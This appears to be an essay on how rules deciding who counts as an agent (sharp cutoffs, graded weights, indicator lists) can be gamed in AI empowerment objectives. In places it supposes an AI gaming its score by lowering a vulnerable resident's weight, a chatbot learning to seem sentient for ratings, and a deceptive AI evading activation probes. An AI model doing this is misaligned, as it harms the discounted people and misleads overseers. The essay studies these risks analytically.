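The 96% rate applies to one floor plan, which the researchers designed to contain a narrow passage, with the user trapped at the start. The later version of the study, in which the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, is a better guide to how common the problem is in similar grids. Neither figure is much help in estimating how often it would happen in a real home or hospital, though these places also have narrow corridors that more than one person needs to use.

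The joint objective that largely prevented this harm was the sum of the two people's empowerment, so, as in the care home example, the assistant would have gained nothing by leaving out the bystander. Yang and colleagues doubt that the method would scale easily to many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take. An AI that has to model everyone it counts therefore has a practical reason to count fewer people, even if its objective doesn't reward it for leaving anyone out.

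In all these experiments the researchers decided who counted, and the assistant could not change their decision. The experiments show that exclusion can harm people, but not that an AI would exclude anyone to improve its score. The prediction that an AI would deliberately change who counts is still theoretical. It rests on the formulas and on the assumption that the AI, or the process that trains it, can influence who is included.

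## How easily can a sharp cutoff be gamed?

An AI or its owner can influence who counts only through the rule for admission, and some rules are easier to exploit than others. Under a sharp cutoff, a tiny change to a being near the threshold can determine whether it counts fully or not at all.

Suppose a city requires laboratories to build larger cages for every animal that scores at least 0.5 bits on the cheese test, in which a mouse can see which of two squares holds the cheese. A mouse that goes to the square with the cheese in 90 trips out of 100 scores 0.53 bits and gets a larger cage, but one that does so in 88 trips scores 0.47 bits and doesn't. A laboratory could therefore avoid paying for the first mouse's larger cage if that mouse went to the wrong square just two more times.

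### Equal above the line

The best-known defence of a cutoff is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), which bases equality on two moral capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. People have these capacities to very different degrees, so it is hard to see how they could make people equal. Rawls answers with what he calls a range property, such as being inside a circle. Every point inside a circle is inside it to the same extent, however close it is to the edge. Similarly, everyone who has the two capacities to a certain minimum degree has the same basic rights. A judge with an excellent sense of fairness may deserve her job, but she has no more liberty than anyone else.

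The philosopher Ian Carter adds that respecting people means not examining how their capacities differ once they have passed the minimum. A polling clerk checks that a voter is old enough, but would insult her by going on to assess how wisely she was likely to vote. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter argues that society should base a person's status on the range property and not directly on the varying abilities beneath it.

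This also protects against gaming in practice, because nobody can lower a person's standing by finding that she reasons a little less well than her neighbour. People have often used theories of human inequality to support self-serving and harmful policies, as Knapp (2007) points out in *Equality and Proportionality*.

But a cutoff makes people equal only in that they all count as agents. Rawls thinks that basing equality on natural abilities seems to undermine equality only because people often assume a theory that maximises something. Anyone applying such a theory has to look for differences between people that affect the total, and an AI that maximises empowerment does this. It may count everyone as an agent on the same terms and then treat them very differently, depending on how much each adds to its score.

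### Where to put the line

Kantian moral theories also rely on a cutoff, because they give equal status to everyone capable of rational agency. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, compares this to a view on which taller is better and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. If height matters so much, it is odd that someone seven feet tall has no higher status than someone who only just qualifies. It is also unclear why the line should be at six feet. Arneson raises both problems for Rawls's range property too. He notes that Rawls never says where the minimum lies, and he sees no clear way to set it that isn't arbitrary.

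*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) rejects the common reply that the line is harmlessly vague, like the line between short and tall people. A vague zone has edges too, and somebody has to explain why one being falls just inside the zone and an almost identical one just outside. Vagueness is also less acceptable when a lot depends on the answer. Parents can tell a child to come home when it gets dark, but whether a being has any rights shouldn't depend on a rule that vague.

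Some sharp lines have a good explanation. The structure of water explains why it freezes at 0°C, and an examination board can decide that the pass mark is 60. The paper argues that no such law of nature sets a line for moral status, and that people could just as easily write their prejudices into a convention. It concludes that thresholds are arbitrary but that we can't do without them. It proposes making the step at the line moderate, so that large differences in status come mainly from a being's distance from the line. The laboratory would then gain much less from two wrong turns. The drawback, according to the paper, is that we can't consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that they rank far above other animals.

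If nobody can explain why a cutoff of 0.5 bits is right and 0.55 is wrong, nobody can show that a laboratory lobbying for 0.55 is mistaken. At 0.55, the mouse that finds the cheese 90 times out of 100 would no longer count as an agent. Defenders of 0.5 need a reason to keep it other than its being correct.

### Why an arbitrary line may hold

The economist Thomas Schelling found such a reason in the way people coordinate. He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. That answer stands out, and each person expects the other to notice it, though nothing makes it the correct one. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

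Enemies can also coordinate in this way. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) discusses why armies didn't use poison gas in the Second World War. They could have agreed on "some gas", for example only against soldiers or only in defence, but each of these limits raises questions about how much and where. "No gas" is simple, and everyone can see when somebody breaks it. Each side also has a reason not to break it first, because the two may not find another limit in time to stop the war from spreading.

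The same reasoning applies to a rule about who counts. Suppose ten beings with agency scores from 1 to 10 all count at first, and only those who count may vote on the threshold. When somebody proposes to exclude the being with a score of 1, the other nine can expect a larger share, so they vote in favour. The being with a score of 2 now has the lowest score and loses the next vote eight to one. If everyone considers only the immediate effect, this continues until two beings are left and their votes tie. The being with a score of 5 would have done better to oppose the first change, because afterwards there is no obvious place to stop. Some writers call a line that people defend for this reason a Schelling fence.

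However, Schelling's argument doesn't support every sharp cutoff. He says a tacit limit must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. A threshold of 0.5 bits on a continuous scale is much closer to "some gas" than to "no gas". Having human parents is a difference in kind, and so is having any score above zero, although the clockwork mouse that always turns left could score above zero if somebody chose its goal carefully.

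A line can also grow stronger with age. Schelling (2005), in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, describes how the taboo on nuclear weapons continued to cover all of them even after engineers had built some that were less powerful than the largest ordinary bombs. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson cited 19 years without nuclear war as a reason why using such a weapon would be a decision of the highest order. A new threshold for agency would have no such history. The nuclear taboo is also only one case, and Schelling allows that luck may have played a part.

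He warns that someone who opposes a cutoff may try to remove it when it hardly matters, so that it is no longer there when it would restrict them. A laboratory that eventually wants to exclude mice could start by asking for an exemption for one species of beetle that it uses in a single experiment. The exemption would save it almost nothing, so few people would bother to object, but the laboratory could later cite it as a precedent.

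### Companies with 49 employees

The best evidence of how people behave near a legal threshold comes from French labour law. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French companies between 1995 and 2007, when those with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France there were more companies than expected just below 50 employees and fewer than expected just above.

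The researchers used the size of the distortion to estimate what the duties cost. In their model, the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour for every company above the line. Some productive companies stay small to avoid them, and the total loss is 3.4% of French GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lose the most, while small companies gain.

These estimates assume that the companies were as small as they said. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the number of employees companies declared on their tax returns with the number in their payroll records. Mistakes in payroll records lead to heavy fines, but a wrong number of employees on the tax return doesn't change a company's taxes, and inspectors rarely check it. The tax returns for 2006 show a large spike at 49 employees. When the researchers recalculated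 each company's size from its payroll records, using the same definition, the spike disappeared.

About half of the companies somewhat below the 50-employee cutoff declared fewer employees than their payroll showed, even though most of them had nothing to gain by it, so much of the mismatch is probably careless counting. But at 50 employees the share rose sharply to about 70%, and carelessness doesn't explain a jump at exactly that point. Companies also became more likely to leave out one employee when they reached 50, two when they reached 51, and so on, in each case just enough to declare 49.

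The false number also helped companies avoid works councils. The share of companies with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% once the declared size passed 49. A trade union looking for companies without a council usually had no other public information about their size.

Most of the bunching in these data therefore seems to come from reporting. A few companies could still have held back from hiring without leaving a visible spike in the payroll curve. Garicano and colleagues also found that their results held up when they allowed for some ways of evading the rules. But Askenazy and colleagues advise caution about any estimate of the cost that assumes companies above the line obey the law.

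The most worrying detail for an agency cutoff is that the under-reporting was still detectable among companies with more than 70 employees, which would have had to dismiss a quarter or more of their staff to get below 50 honestly. When lying is easy, even a being well above the cutoff could be reported as falling below it.

### Keeping a being just below the line

The laboratory could use any of the five ways of gaming a classification to get its mouse below the threshold, currently 0.5 bits. Rewriting the criterion would affect the most animals, since raising the threshold to 0.55 would exclude every mouse that performs like this one. It would also be the easiest to notice, because the threshold is a single published number.

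The other methods are less conspicuous. An inspector who sympathises with the laboratory could apply the test with bias by recording two hesitant turns as mistakes. The laboratory could also select the evidence, without interfering with the mouse or falsifying a number, by running the test five times and submitting only the worst result. A mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time on average will, by chance, find it 88 times or fewer in about 30% of runs of 100 trips, so the worst of five runs has an 83% chance of being a failing score.

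The boundaries of a software system are easier to redraw than those of a mouse. Suppose a company's assistant would pass a test that requires a system both to form plans and to carry them out. The company can split the assistant into a program that plans and a program that acts, and have the two exchange messages. Neither program passes the test alone, so the company owes nothing to either, although together they do what the assistant did before.

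The remaining way to game the cutoff is to alter the being itself. If the laboratory feeds its mice just before the test, they will care less about cheese for an hour, and the low score will misrepresent them. If it raises them in the dark so that they never learn to search for food, the low score will be accurate. Rawls partly answers this problem, because his minimum requires a capacity but not its exercise. An infant qualifies although she can't yet act on a sense of justice, and so does a person who would have developed one if not for poverty or bad luck. Under a similar rule for mice, the laboratory couldn't disqualify them by raising them in the dark.

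This answer works less well for a being that somebody designs. Rawls means a potential that people normally realise in due course, and an infant has a normal course of development that doesn't depend on her parents' finances. A program has only the course that its developer chooses. If a test requires an assistant to keep a goal for 30 days, a company can build one whose memory lasts 29 days, without taking anything away from the assistant, which never had a longer memory. Inspectors could ask what the assistant could do with more memory or further training, but then almost any program might qualify.

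People who want something counted as an agent also need only a small change. The man who registered nine simple programs would have to bring each one just over the line to receive nine full shares. He has no reason to give the programs more agency than that.

### Conditions under which a cutoff works

A cutoff is hard to exploit when few beings are near it. Rawls's minimum is meant to be easy to reach, and he thinks the overwhelming majority of people are above it. The city could copy this by lowering its threshold from 0.5 bits to 0.1. The laboratory's mouse would then have to drop from 90 successes in 100 to 68 before it stopped counting as an agent, which won't happen by luck or through a few doubtful decisions by an inspector. But a lower threshold would also admit weaker programs, which somebody could produce by the thousand.

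Distance from the cutoff helps only if the measurement is also hard or risky to falsify. The French payroll records were more reliable than the tax returns because payroll software produced them automatically and errors brought fines. An agency test would need similar safeguards, especially since the company that builds an AI system will often hold the logs.

Rawls takes another precaution that would work with any cutoff. He says that reaching the minimum is enough for equal justice, but not that it is necessary, and he thinks it unwise in practice to deny anyone justice for falling short. Someone who wants to exclude a being therefore can't do so just by showing that it falls below the cutoff. An AI that divides limited resources still has to decide how to treat everyone below it, so it would need some other reason to include them, such as having human parents.

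Artificial agents make it harder to set a cutoff with no cases close to it. A legislator could put a threshold in the gap between chimpanzees and humans without affecting any existing species. But developers can build systems at almost any level of ability, and once crossing a threshold brings burdens, they have a reason to build many systems just below it.

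## How easily can graded weights be gamed?

Under a graded weight, a being with slightly less agency counts slightly less, so a developer has no threshold to stop just below.

Suppose the city replaces its cutoff for laboratory mice with a rule that every mouse gets 1,000 square centimetres of cage for each bit it scores on the cheese test. A mouse that finds the cheese 90 times out of 100 gets 531 square centimetres. With two more wrong turns it would get 471, whereas under the cutoff it would have lost its claim to a larger cage. The laboratory no longer has a special reason to push a mouse below any particular score, and the city doesn't have to justify a cutoff of 0.5 bits rather than 0.55. However, the laboratory now saves a little space whenever any of its mice takes a wrong turn.

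### Why status might come in degrees

The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the best-known defence of graded status in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He summarises it in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, saying that the features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, and that without some special reason to the contrary, those who have more of them should count for more. On this view, people count for more than animals, and some animals count for more than others. Kagan doesn't mean to excuse how people treat animals now, which he considers a moral horror.

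One of Kagan's examples is a person and a mouse with equally bad toothaches, and enough painkiller for only one of them. He would help the person because she has a higher status. But he admits that someone could make the same choice for a different reason, for instance because she will remember the pain for longer and so has more at stake.

Kagan's theory suits a rule about agents better than most, because he thinks a being can matter without feeling anything. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, quote his definition of agency as "having various preferences and desires and acting on them". They object that a thermostat might then qualify, as might moss, which grows away from the sun. He replied to them that one could require more complex representations of the world, but they doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of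 complexity.

The philosopher David DeGrazia distinguished two models of graded status in *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008). Allegri explains both in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* (2021). In the unequal consideration model, the same pain matters more in one being than in another. One version is a sliding scale with humans at the top, great apes and dolphins a bit lower, then elephants and monkeys, and so on down past rodents. In the unequal interests model, the same pain matters equally whoever feels it, but some beings have more to lose. For example, a person usually loses more by dying than a mouse does.

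DeGrazia only partly supports graded weights. In 1991 he believed in differences of moral status, partly because denying them seemed to imply that there is no more reason to save a person than a trout. According to Douglas's *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, he later tentatively defended the view that all sentient beings have the same status. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) also give equal weight to comparable interests, but they hold that the rights of less self-aware beings are easier to override.

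### Putting a weight into the total

None of these philosophers was writing about empowerment, so the formulas here are reconstructions. The simplest method is to multiply each being's power, I, by its weight, w, and add up the results:

total = Σ w × I

An octopus with 4 bits of power and a weight of ½ would add 2 bits to the total. The formula counts ability twice, because a being that can do more is likely to have both more power and a higher agency score. A being that scores half as much as another on both adds only a quarter as much. Following DeGrazia's unequal interests model, we could give every being a weight of 1 and let only the power differ. This leaves one fewer number to dispute, but an inspector who halves the octopus's measured power lowers the total as much as one who halves its weight.

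Weights can also enter Heitzig and Potham's formula:

P = −log₂ Σ w × 2^(−ξI)

With ξ = 1, halving somebody's weight raises P as much as giving her one more bit of power. In the care home, cutting the paralysed resident's weight from 1 to ½ lowers the sum from 1.25 to 0.75, so P rises from −0.32 to 0.42. A device that gave her one bit would raise P by the same amount, but it would also help her. Even cutting her weight from 1 to 0.9 raises P as much as giving her 0.15 bits. An AI that could adjust weights would therefore have a reason to keep lowering hers, and each cut would bring P closer to its value if she were left out.

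### Why small reductions add up

Under the graded rule, the laboratory gains by cheating on any mouse, not only on those near 0.5 bits. Suppose it has 10,000 mice that are each right 90% of the time, and an inspector records one hesitant turn per mouse as a mistake. Each mouse loses about 31 square centimetres, which saves the laboratory about 31 square metres in total.

No single result looks suspicious, since a mouse's score normally varies by about three trips from one run of 100 to the next. The bias is easier to detect in the total for many mice. If an independent inspector retested 400 of them, chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 85 trips, while the biased recording would shift them apart by about 400. But the retest takes 40,000 trips, and no individual score would give anyone a reason to order it.

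The laboratory can save more by choosing the scale. A mouse that is right 90% of the time could get a weight of 0.9 (its success rate), 0.8 (how far it is from guessing to perfection), or 0.53 (its score in bits). All three scales rank better-than-chance mice in the same order, so under a cutoff the city's choice of scale makes no difference, provided that it converts the threshold too. Under a graded rule, moving from the first scale to the last cuts the mouse's weight by 41%, even though its results stay the same.

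Graded weights also reopen the question of equality among people. Ordinary adults differ in abilities, so on a continuous scale they differ slightly in status. Kagan thinks these differences are small enough to ignore, and in practice he would use only a few broad levels. But an AI that maximises a weighted total would act on them. If two patients with weights of 1.00 and 0.99 would benefit equally from the only available device, it would always choose the first.

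### How people use imprecision

Inspectors may bias a judgement without intending to cheat. *Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) distinguishes the factors people think they should consider from those they want to consider but know they shouldn't. In two studies set in different contexts, the improper factors had more influence when the proper ones were ambiguous, or "elastic". The results suggested that people were justifying their judgements to themselves.

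An inspector who is fond of the laboratory's owner has little room for bias when she counts a mouse's trips to the cheese. But if she has to rate the mouse's "persistence" from 0 to 1, and anything from 0.5 to 0.7 seems fair, Hsee's result suggests that she will lean towards 0.5.

The same imprecision may also limit the inspector. Schweitzer and Hsee (2002), in *Stretching the Truth*, ran four experiments on how people with something to gain report uncertain information that only they have. The vagueness of the information limited how far people stretched it in their own favor. The inspector might therefore write 0.5 but not 0.1.

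In 2016, Christine Exley found a related pattern in choices about money. Her participants chose between certain and risky payments to themselves, between certain and risky donations to a charity, and between a risky payment and a risky donation. According to Ridout (2020), they counted risk against the donation when the donation was riskier, but in favour of the payment when the payment was riskier. Ridout explains this with a model in which people consider only choices that a good and reasonable person could make. This leaves them free to follow their own preference where such people would disagree. If experts put an octopus's weight anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the aquarium owner could choose 0.3 and still feel reasonable.

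The range of expert opinion may be biased. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports that people's intuition that animals have lower status partly reflects a preference for their own species, regardless of differences in mental ability.

These experiments did not concern agency, and they are more relevant to vague criteria than to graded ones. The cheese test is graded but precise, while "pursues goals in a meaningful way" is vague even with a sharp cutoff. A graded rule is riskier mainly because any stretching of the criteria changes the result. Under a cutoff, lowering the octopus's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 matters only if the cutoff lies between those numbers.

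### Many faint agents

The man who registered nine simple programs as agents would gain much less under a graded rule. If each person has a weight of 1 and each program a weight of 0.01, his nine programs raise his share of the machine from 33% to only 35%, instead of the 83% he got when they counted fully. But if he registers 900 programs, their weights sum to 9 and he has 83% again. He needs a hundred times as many programs to get the same share, which is a weak defence if making another copy takes almost no effort.

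Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider the same problem with programs that may deserve to count. Given enough hardware, a digital mind can be copied quickly and exactly, so a population that would take humans centuries to produce could appear within a fraction of a lifetime. If all these minds had an equal claim to a basic income, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. If the money went wherever it did the most good, it would go to the minds that cost the least to support, since the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

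A minimum level of agency would exclude thermostats, and the weight could rise gradually from zero at that minimum so that just crossing it made almost no difference. But any program above the minimum would have some weight, so enough copies of it would still outweigh a person.

### Sharing one weight among the copies

Copying gains nothing if splitting or copying a system leaves its total weight unchanged. For a system S that becomes several systems S₁ to Sₙ, the condition is:

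w(S₁) + w(S₂) + … + w(Sₙ) = w(S)

If the man copies one program 900 times, the copies together still weigh 0.01. This condition is also a reconstruction, but Shulman and Bostrom come close to it when they discuss elections. They suggest that if people could duplicate themselves, anyone who did so might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds that once somebody can mass-produce minds to support any cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

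The condition has a serious drawback if the copies really are separate agents. Suppose an uploaded woman becomes a thousand copies, who then make different friends and take up different work. Each has a weight of 0.001. An AI that maximises the weighted sum would give one bit of power to a single ordinary person rather than one bit each to 900 of the copies. If the copies can suffer, the injustice may be large. Bostrom and Shulman think running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, and Bostrom had already argued in *Quantity of experience* (2006) that copying a brain creates more experience.

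Bostrom and Shulman reply that two beings can have the same moral status without having the same political power, so the law could limit the votes of illegally mass-produced copies without denying that the copies matter. This distinction is hard to make in an empowerment total, because the same weight limits how much a copy can take from others and determines how much the AI does for that copy.

Somebody could even use the condition against someone else. A thief who stole the woman's program and ran 999 copies would cut the woman's weight to a thousandth of what it was. To prevent this, the rule would have to take the copies' weight from whoever made them and leave the woman's unchanged.

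Officials would also have to decide what counts as a copy. The man could ask an AI to write 900 different programs that all do what he wants. Two uploads of the same person might have little in common after twenty years. Nobody would make a newborn share her parents' weight, although Shulman and Bostrom suspect that societies would restrict reproduction if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes.

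### One agent that outweighs everyone

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the danger of a population that outweighs humans by its numbers with the danger of an individual who outweighs them alone. The two call for different safeguards, because dividing a weight among copies does not limit a single system whose weight is enormous from the start.

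Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient. Some philosophers deny that anyone could have more than the full status of a person. Kagan accepts the possibility and finds it humbling but not objectionable. In a weighted sum, one bit of power for an AI system with a weight of 1,000 would count as much as one bit for each of a thousand people.

Heitzig and Potham's formula would normally give a powerful agent little influence, but a large weight undoes this. With a weight of 1,000 and 10 bits of power, the system adds 1,000/1,024, or about 0.98, to the sum that the AI tries to keep small. If the system lost one bit, its term would double, so preventing that loss would count as much as raising the paralysed resident from 0 bits to more than 5.

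A designer could cap every weight at 1. The owner of a strong system that would otherwise have a weight of 1,000 might then split it into a thousand weaker systems that each reach the cap, and get the full 1,000 back. To prevent both domination and splitting, the cap has to apply to the combined weight of a system and all its copies and parts.

Without such a cap, whether owners prefer many small agents or one large one depends on how weight grows with cost. Suppose an owner has €100 to spend. If a program's weight is the square root of its cost in euros, one €100 program weighs 10, while a hundred €1 programs weigh 100 in total. If weight is the square of cost, the single program weighs 10,000 and the hundred small ones still weigh 100. Shulman and Bostrom make the same argument about welfare, and think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient.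 Dividing the budget makes no difference only when weight is exactly proportional to cost, and then anyone who spends twice as much gets twice the weight.

Another protection is to reserve a share for humans regardless of the weights. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds that benefit from them extremely efficiently, and 0.01% to humans. They think humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because advanced digital minds could create so much wealth. Nobody could take the reserved share by manipulating the weights. But their estimate depends on astronomical wealth, and there is no such wealth to divide in a care home or on a shared computer.

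### Turning agency down

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a control that could lower an AI system's agency while it runs, whereas raising mice in the dark to make them worse at finding food takes months. They want to make agents built on language models safer, and they measure agency along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, independent operation is how much it can do without asking a human, and goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

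Each dimension would have an "agency slider" running from −1 to 1. It would work like this:

1. Engineers run the model through scenarios that involve the trait and use its activations to train two probes, which are simple formulas that pick out a pattern. The reader probe estimates how strongly the trait is present. The control probe supplies a direction, v, in which to push the activations.
2. An operator chooses a target on the slider.
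3. While the model runs, the software changes its activations from h to h + αv. It adjusts the number α until the reader probe's score reaches the target.

The design adapts earlier work by Yida Chen and colleagues, who used probes to find and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Sliders for agency could let regulators set limits for particular industries and an absolute ceiling, and let insurers charge more for systems with more agency. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach still needs to be validated empirically.

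These scores were not proposed as a way to decide how much a system counts, but a graded agency weight would need some such measure. Suppose an AI divides computing time among agents by weight, and a company wants its assistant to receive less so that its staff get more. The company turns the assistant's persistence slider down before the inspection and back up afterwards. Under a cutoff, this would help only if the assistant fell below the line, but under a graded rule, each notch down would leave more computing time for the staff.

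If the company leaves the slider down permanently, the lower weight is accurate, so the company hasn't gamed the measurement, just as it didn't when it permanently wiped its assistant's memory. The company then benefits under the graded rule from removing the ability the rule was meant to protect.

The company would also have a respectable explanation, because lower agency may really make the assistant safer and cheaper to insure. Someone who wanted to inflate a program's weight would have to turn its sliders up, and a safety ceiling would limit how far they could go. Safety rules would therefore restrict attempts to inflate a system's agency but help justify reducing it.

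The reader probe would be poor evidence in such a dispute. The software pushes the activations until that probe gives the chosen score, so the score may show little more than where the operator set the slider. Boddy and Joseph argue that a deceptive AI would find it harder to fool a probe of its activations than a test of its outputs, but this does not protect against a dishonest operator who controls both the probe and the slider. Inspectors could use a separate test and base the system's weight on the highest setting its slider allows, so that the company would gain nothing by turning it down. The company could then train the lower setting into the model permanently.

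## How easily can a list of several indicators be gamed?

A company that trains its assistant to give up sooner will lower any score that depends on persistence alone. If inspectors also look for planning, learning and other indicators, the company has to suppress several abilities at once, and an assistant that can't plan is hard to sell. This is the main advantage of using several indicators, but how well it works depends largely on whether they are separate.

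### Eight signs of pain

The best-developed list concerns animals. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, examined more than 300 studies to help the British government decide whether octopuses, crabs and their relatives can feel. They used eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors for harmful things such as extreme heat or broken skin.
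2. Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those parts of the brain.
4. Painkillers, or similar chemicals in its own body, change how it responds to harm.
5. It weighs harm against reward, for instance by abandoning good food only when the harm becomes severe.
6. It protects an injury, for instance by tending the wound.
7. It learns to link harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
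8. When injured, it values a painkiller, for instance by preferring a place where it can get one.

No single criterion proves sentience. Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish do not convincingly meet any. For each group of animals, Birch and colleagues rated their confidence that it met each criterion, from "no confidence" to "very high confidence". They then counted the criteria rated high or very high. Seven or eight amount to very strong evidence of sentience, five or six to strong evidence, three or four to substantial evidence and two to some evidence. With fewer than two, sentience is "unknown or unlikely".

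| Animals | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |

A later review, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, raised squid to five.

If the government had required animals to meet five criteria, it would have protected crabs and left out lobsters. Birch and colleagues advised against that and recommended protecting every species in both groups, because the law already protects all vertebrates based on research on a few, such as rats. In November 2021 the government announced that it would protect both groups, and LSE, where Birch works, credits his findings for the change. The resulting Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 concerns how ministers consider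 animals when making policy, so it did not itself ban boiling lobsters alive.

### From consciousness to agency

The best-known list of indicators for AI is about consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators, mostly from scientific theories of how consciousness arises in the brain. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when many specialised parts of the mind can use it at once, so one indicator is a mechanism that broadcasts information to all of a system's parts. The journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents the method as a way to inform degrees of belief about whether a particular system is conscious. It sets no minimum number of indicators that a system must have to pass.

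Neither list tests for agency. One of the 14 indicators is the ability to learn from feedback and pursue competing goals flexibly, but it is included as evidence of consciousness. How an octopus weighs danger against food is evidence about its goals as well as its feelings, but its nociceptors are little evidence of whether it pursues goals.

Other researchers have proposed signs that suit agency better. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that an AI system might matter morally either by being conscious or by being "robustly agentic". As signs of robust agency, they suggest certain forms of planning, reasoning and choosing between actions. They claim only a realistic possibility that such abilities are enough for moral status. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, sets three conditions for being a person: agency, an understanding of other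 minds, and self-awareness. For Ward, a system has agency to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour to achieve coherent goals in a range of environments.

Nobody has adopted an official list for agency, but one assembled from these proposals might look like this:

1. The system pursues the same goal in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. It tries another method when the first one fails.
3. It plans several steps ahead.
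4. It weighs competing goals against each other.
5. It learns better methods from the results of its actions.
6. It works out what other agents believe or want.
7. It knows what it can and can't do, and acts accordingly.
8. It can reconsider its own goals and change them.

An octopus might show the first five signs, and a rule that requires any five would then just barely include it. In contrast, Ward's three conditions are all necessary for personhood, as Abel and colleagues' four are for agency. Ward's second condition includes the use of language, so no octopus would qualify.

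### Signs that a system can copy

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations in which the company's language model, LaMDA, generated a statement that being turned off would be like death. Lemoine believed LaMDA was sentient. Google called his claims unfounded and fired him for breaking its data security rules.

In an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that YFile (2023) reproduced, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch used this case to explain what they call the gaming problem. When a person says she is afraid, that is evidence of fear. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of fear that other people found believable. It can produce a convincing description whether or not it feels anything, so its description is not evidence of fear.

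Andrews and Birch use "gaming" more broadly than it has been used here, because nobody has to gain from it or intend to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. A visitor who didn't know this might think someone was torturing a sentient robot, although its makers never meant to fool anyone. But a motive can easily arise. If users rate a chatbot more highly when they believe it has feelings, training it for high ratings may teach it to seem sentient.

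Researchers studying animals look for many different signs of sentience so that they don't have to rely on one doubtful sign. A crab doesn't know the eight criteria Birch and colleagues chose and has no access to human writing about pain, so if it meets five of them, sentience is a better explanation than an attempt to meet the criteria. In *Testing for Sentience in AI*, Birch (2024) explains why this strategy fails for a system that has information about the criteria. All the signs may be present because the system is sentient, or because it has learned what people find persuasive. Birch compares this to a company that knows what makes customers think a product is green and uses that knowledge to make a product look green when it isn't.

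The mathematics of evidence shows how much difference this makes. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, gives the standard formula for consciousness, and it has the same form for agency:

new odds of agency = old odds × (probability of the sign in an agent / probability of the sign in a non-agent)

Suppose the odds that a program is an agent start at 1 to 10, and each of the eight signs is twice as common in agents as in non-agents. If the signs arise independently, together they multiply the odds by 2⁸, or 256, to about 26 to 1 in favour of agency. If all eight have a single cause, they count as one sign and only double the odds, to 1 to 5. If the program copied all eight from human text and would have shown them whether or not it was an agent, the odds stay at 1 to 10, and adding more copied signs wouldn't change them.

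Indicators of agency are harder to game than indicators of sentience. A program that writes "I never give up" has only copied a sentence, but one that meets a locked door, looks for another entrance and gets in has overcome an obstacle. If agency means pursuing goals flexibly, then a good enough imitation of it in enough different situations is agency. A perfect imitation of a grimace, however, might involve no pain. But some accounts of agency require more than behaviour, such as López-Díaz and Gershenson's, which requires self-maintenance.

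### Looking inside the system

Andrews and Birch conclude that inspectors need signs below the level of behaviour that a system can't fake, such as the kinds of computation it performs. The 14 indicators for AI were an attempt to find such signs. But Andrews and Birch think current theories of consciousness aren't ready to provide them, because researchers developed those theories to explain evidence from humans. We can't tell which features of the human brain are essential to consciousness and which are accidents of our evolution. They propose studying animals such as octopuses, bees and crabs, whose sentience may have evolved separately. If all of them share a feature, it is more likely to be essential.

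Koach raises two further difficulties. Researchers have no AI systems that they know to be conscious and none that they know are not, so they can't test how strongly an indicator supports consciousness in AI. They also have no independent evidence that a feature linked to consciousness in animals has the same link in a machine. The lack of known cases also prevents them from testing combinations of indicators, so nobody can currently say whether the right multiplier for the 14 indicators is closer to 2 or to 256.

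The position is a little better for agency, because researchers can build simple systems with known goals and test their methods on them. But the results so far are modest. For example, Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read a network's task from its raw weights and failed.

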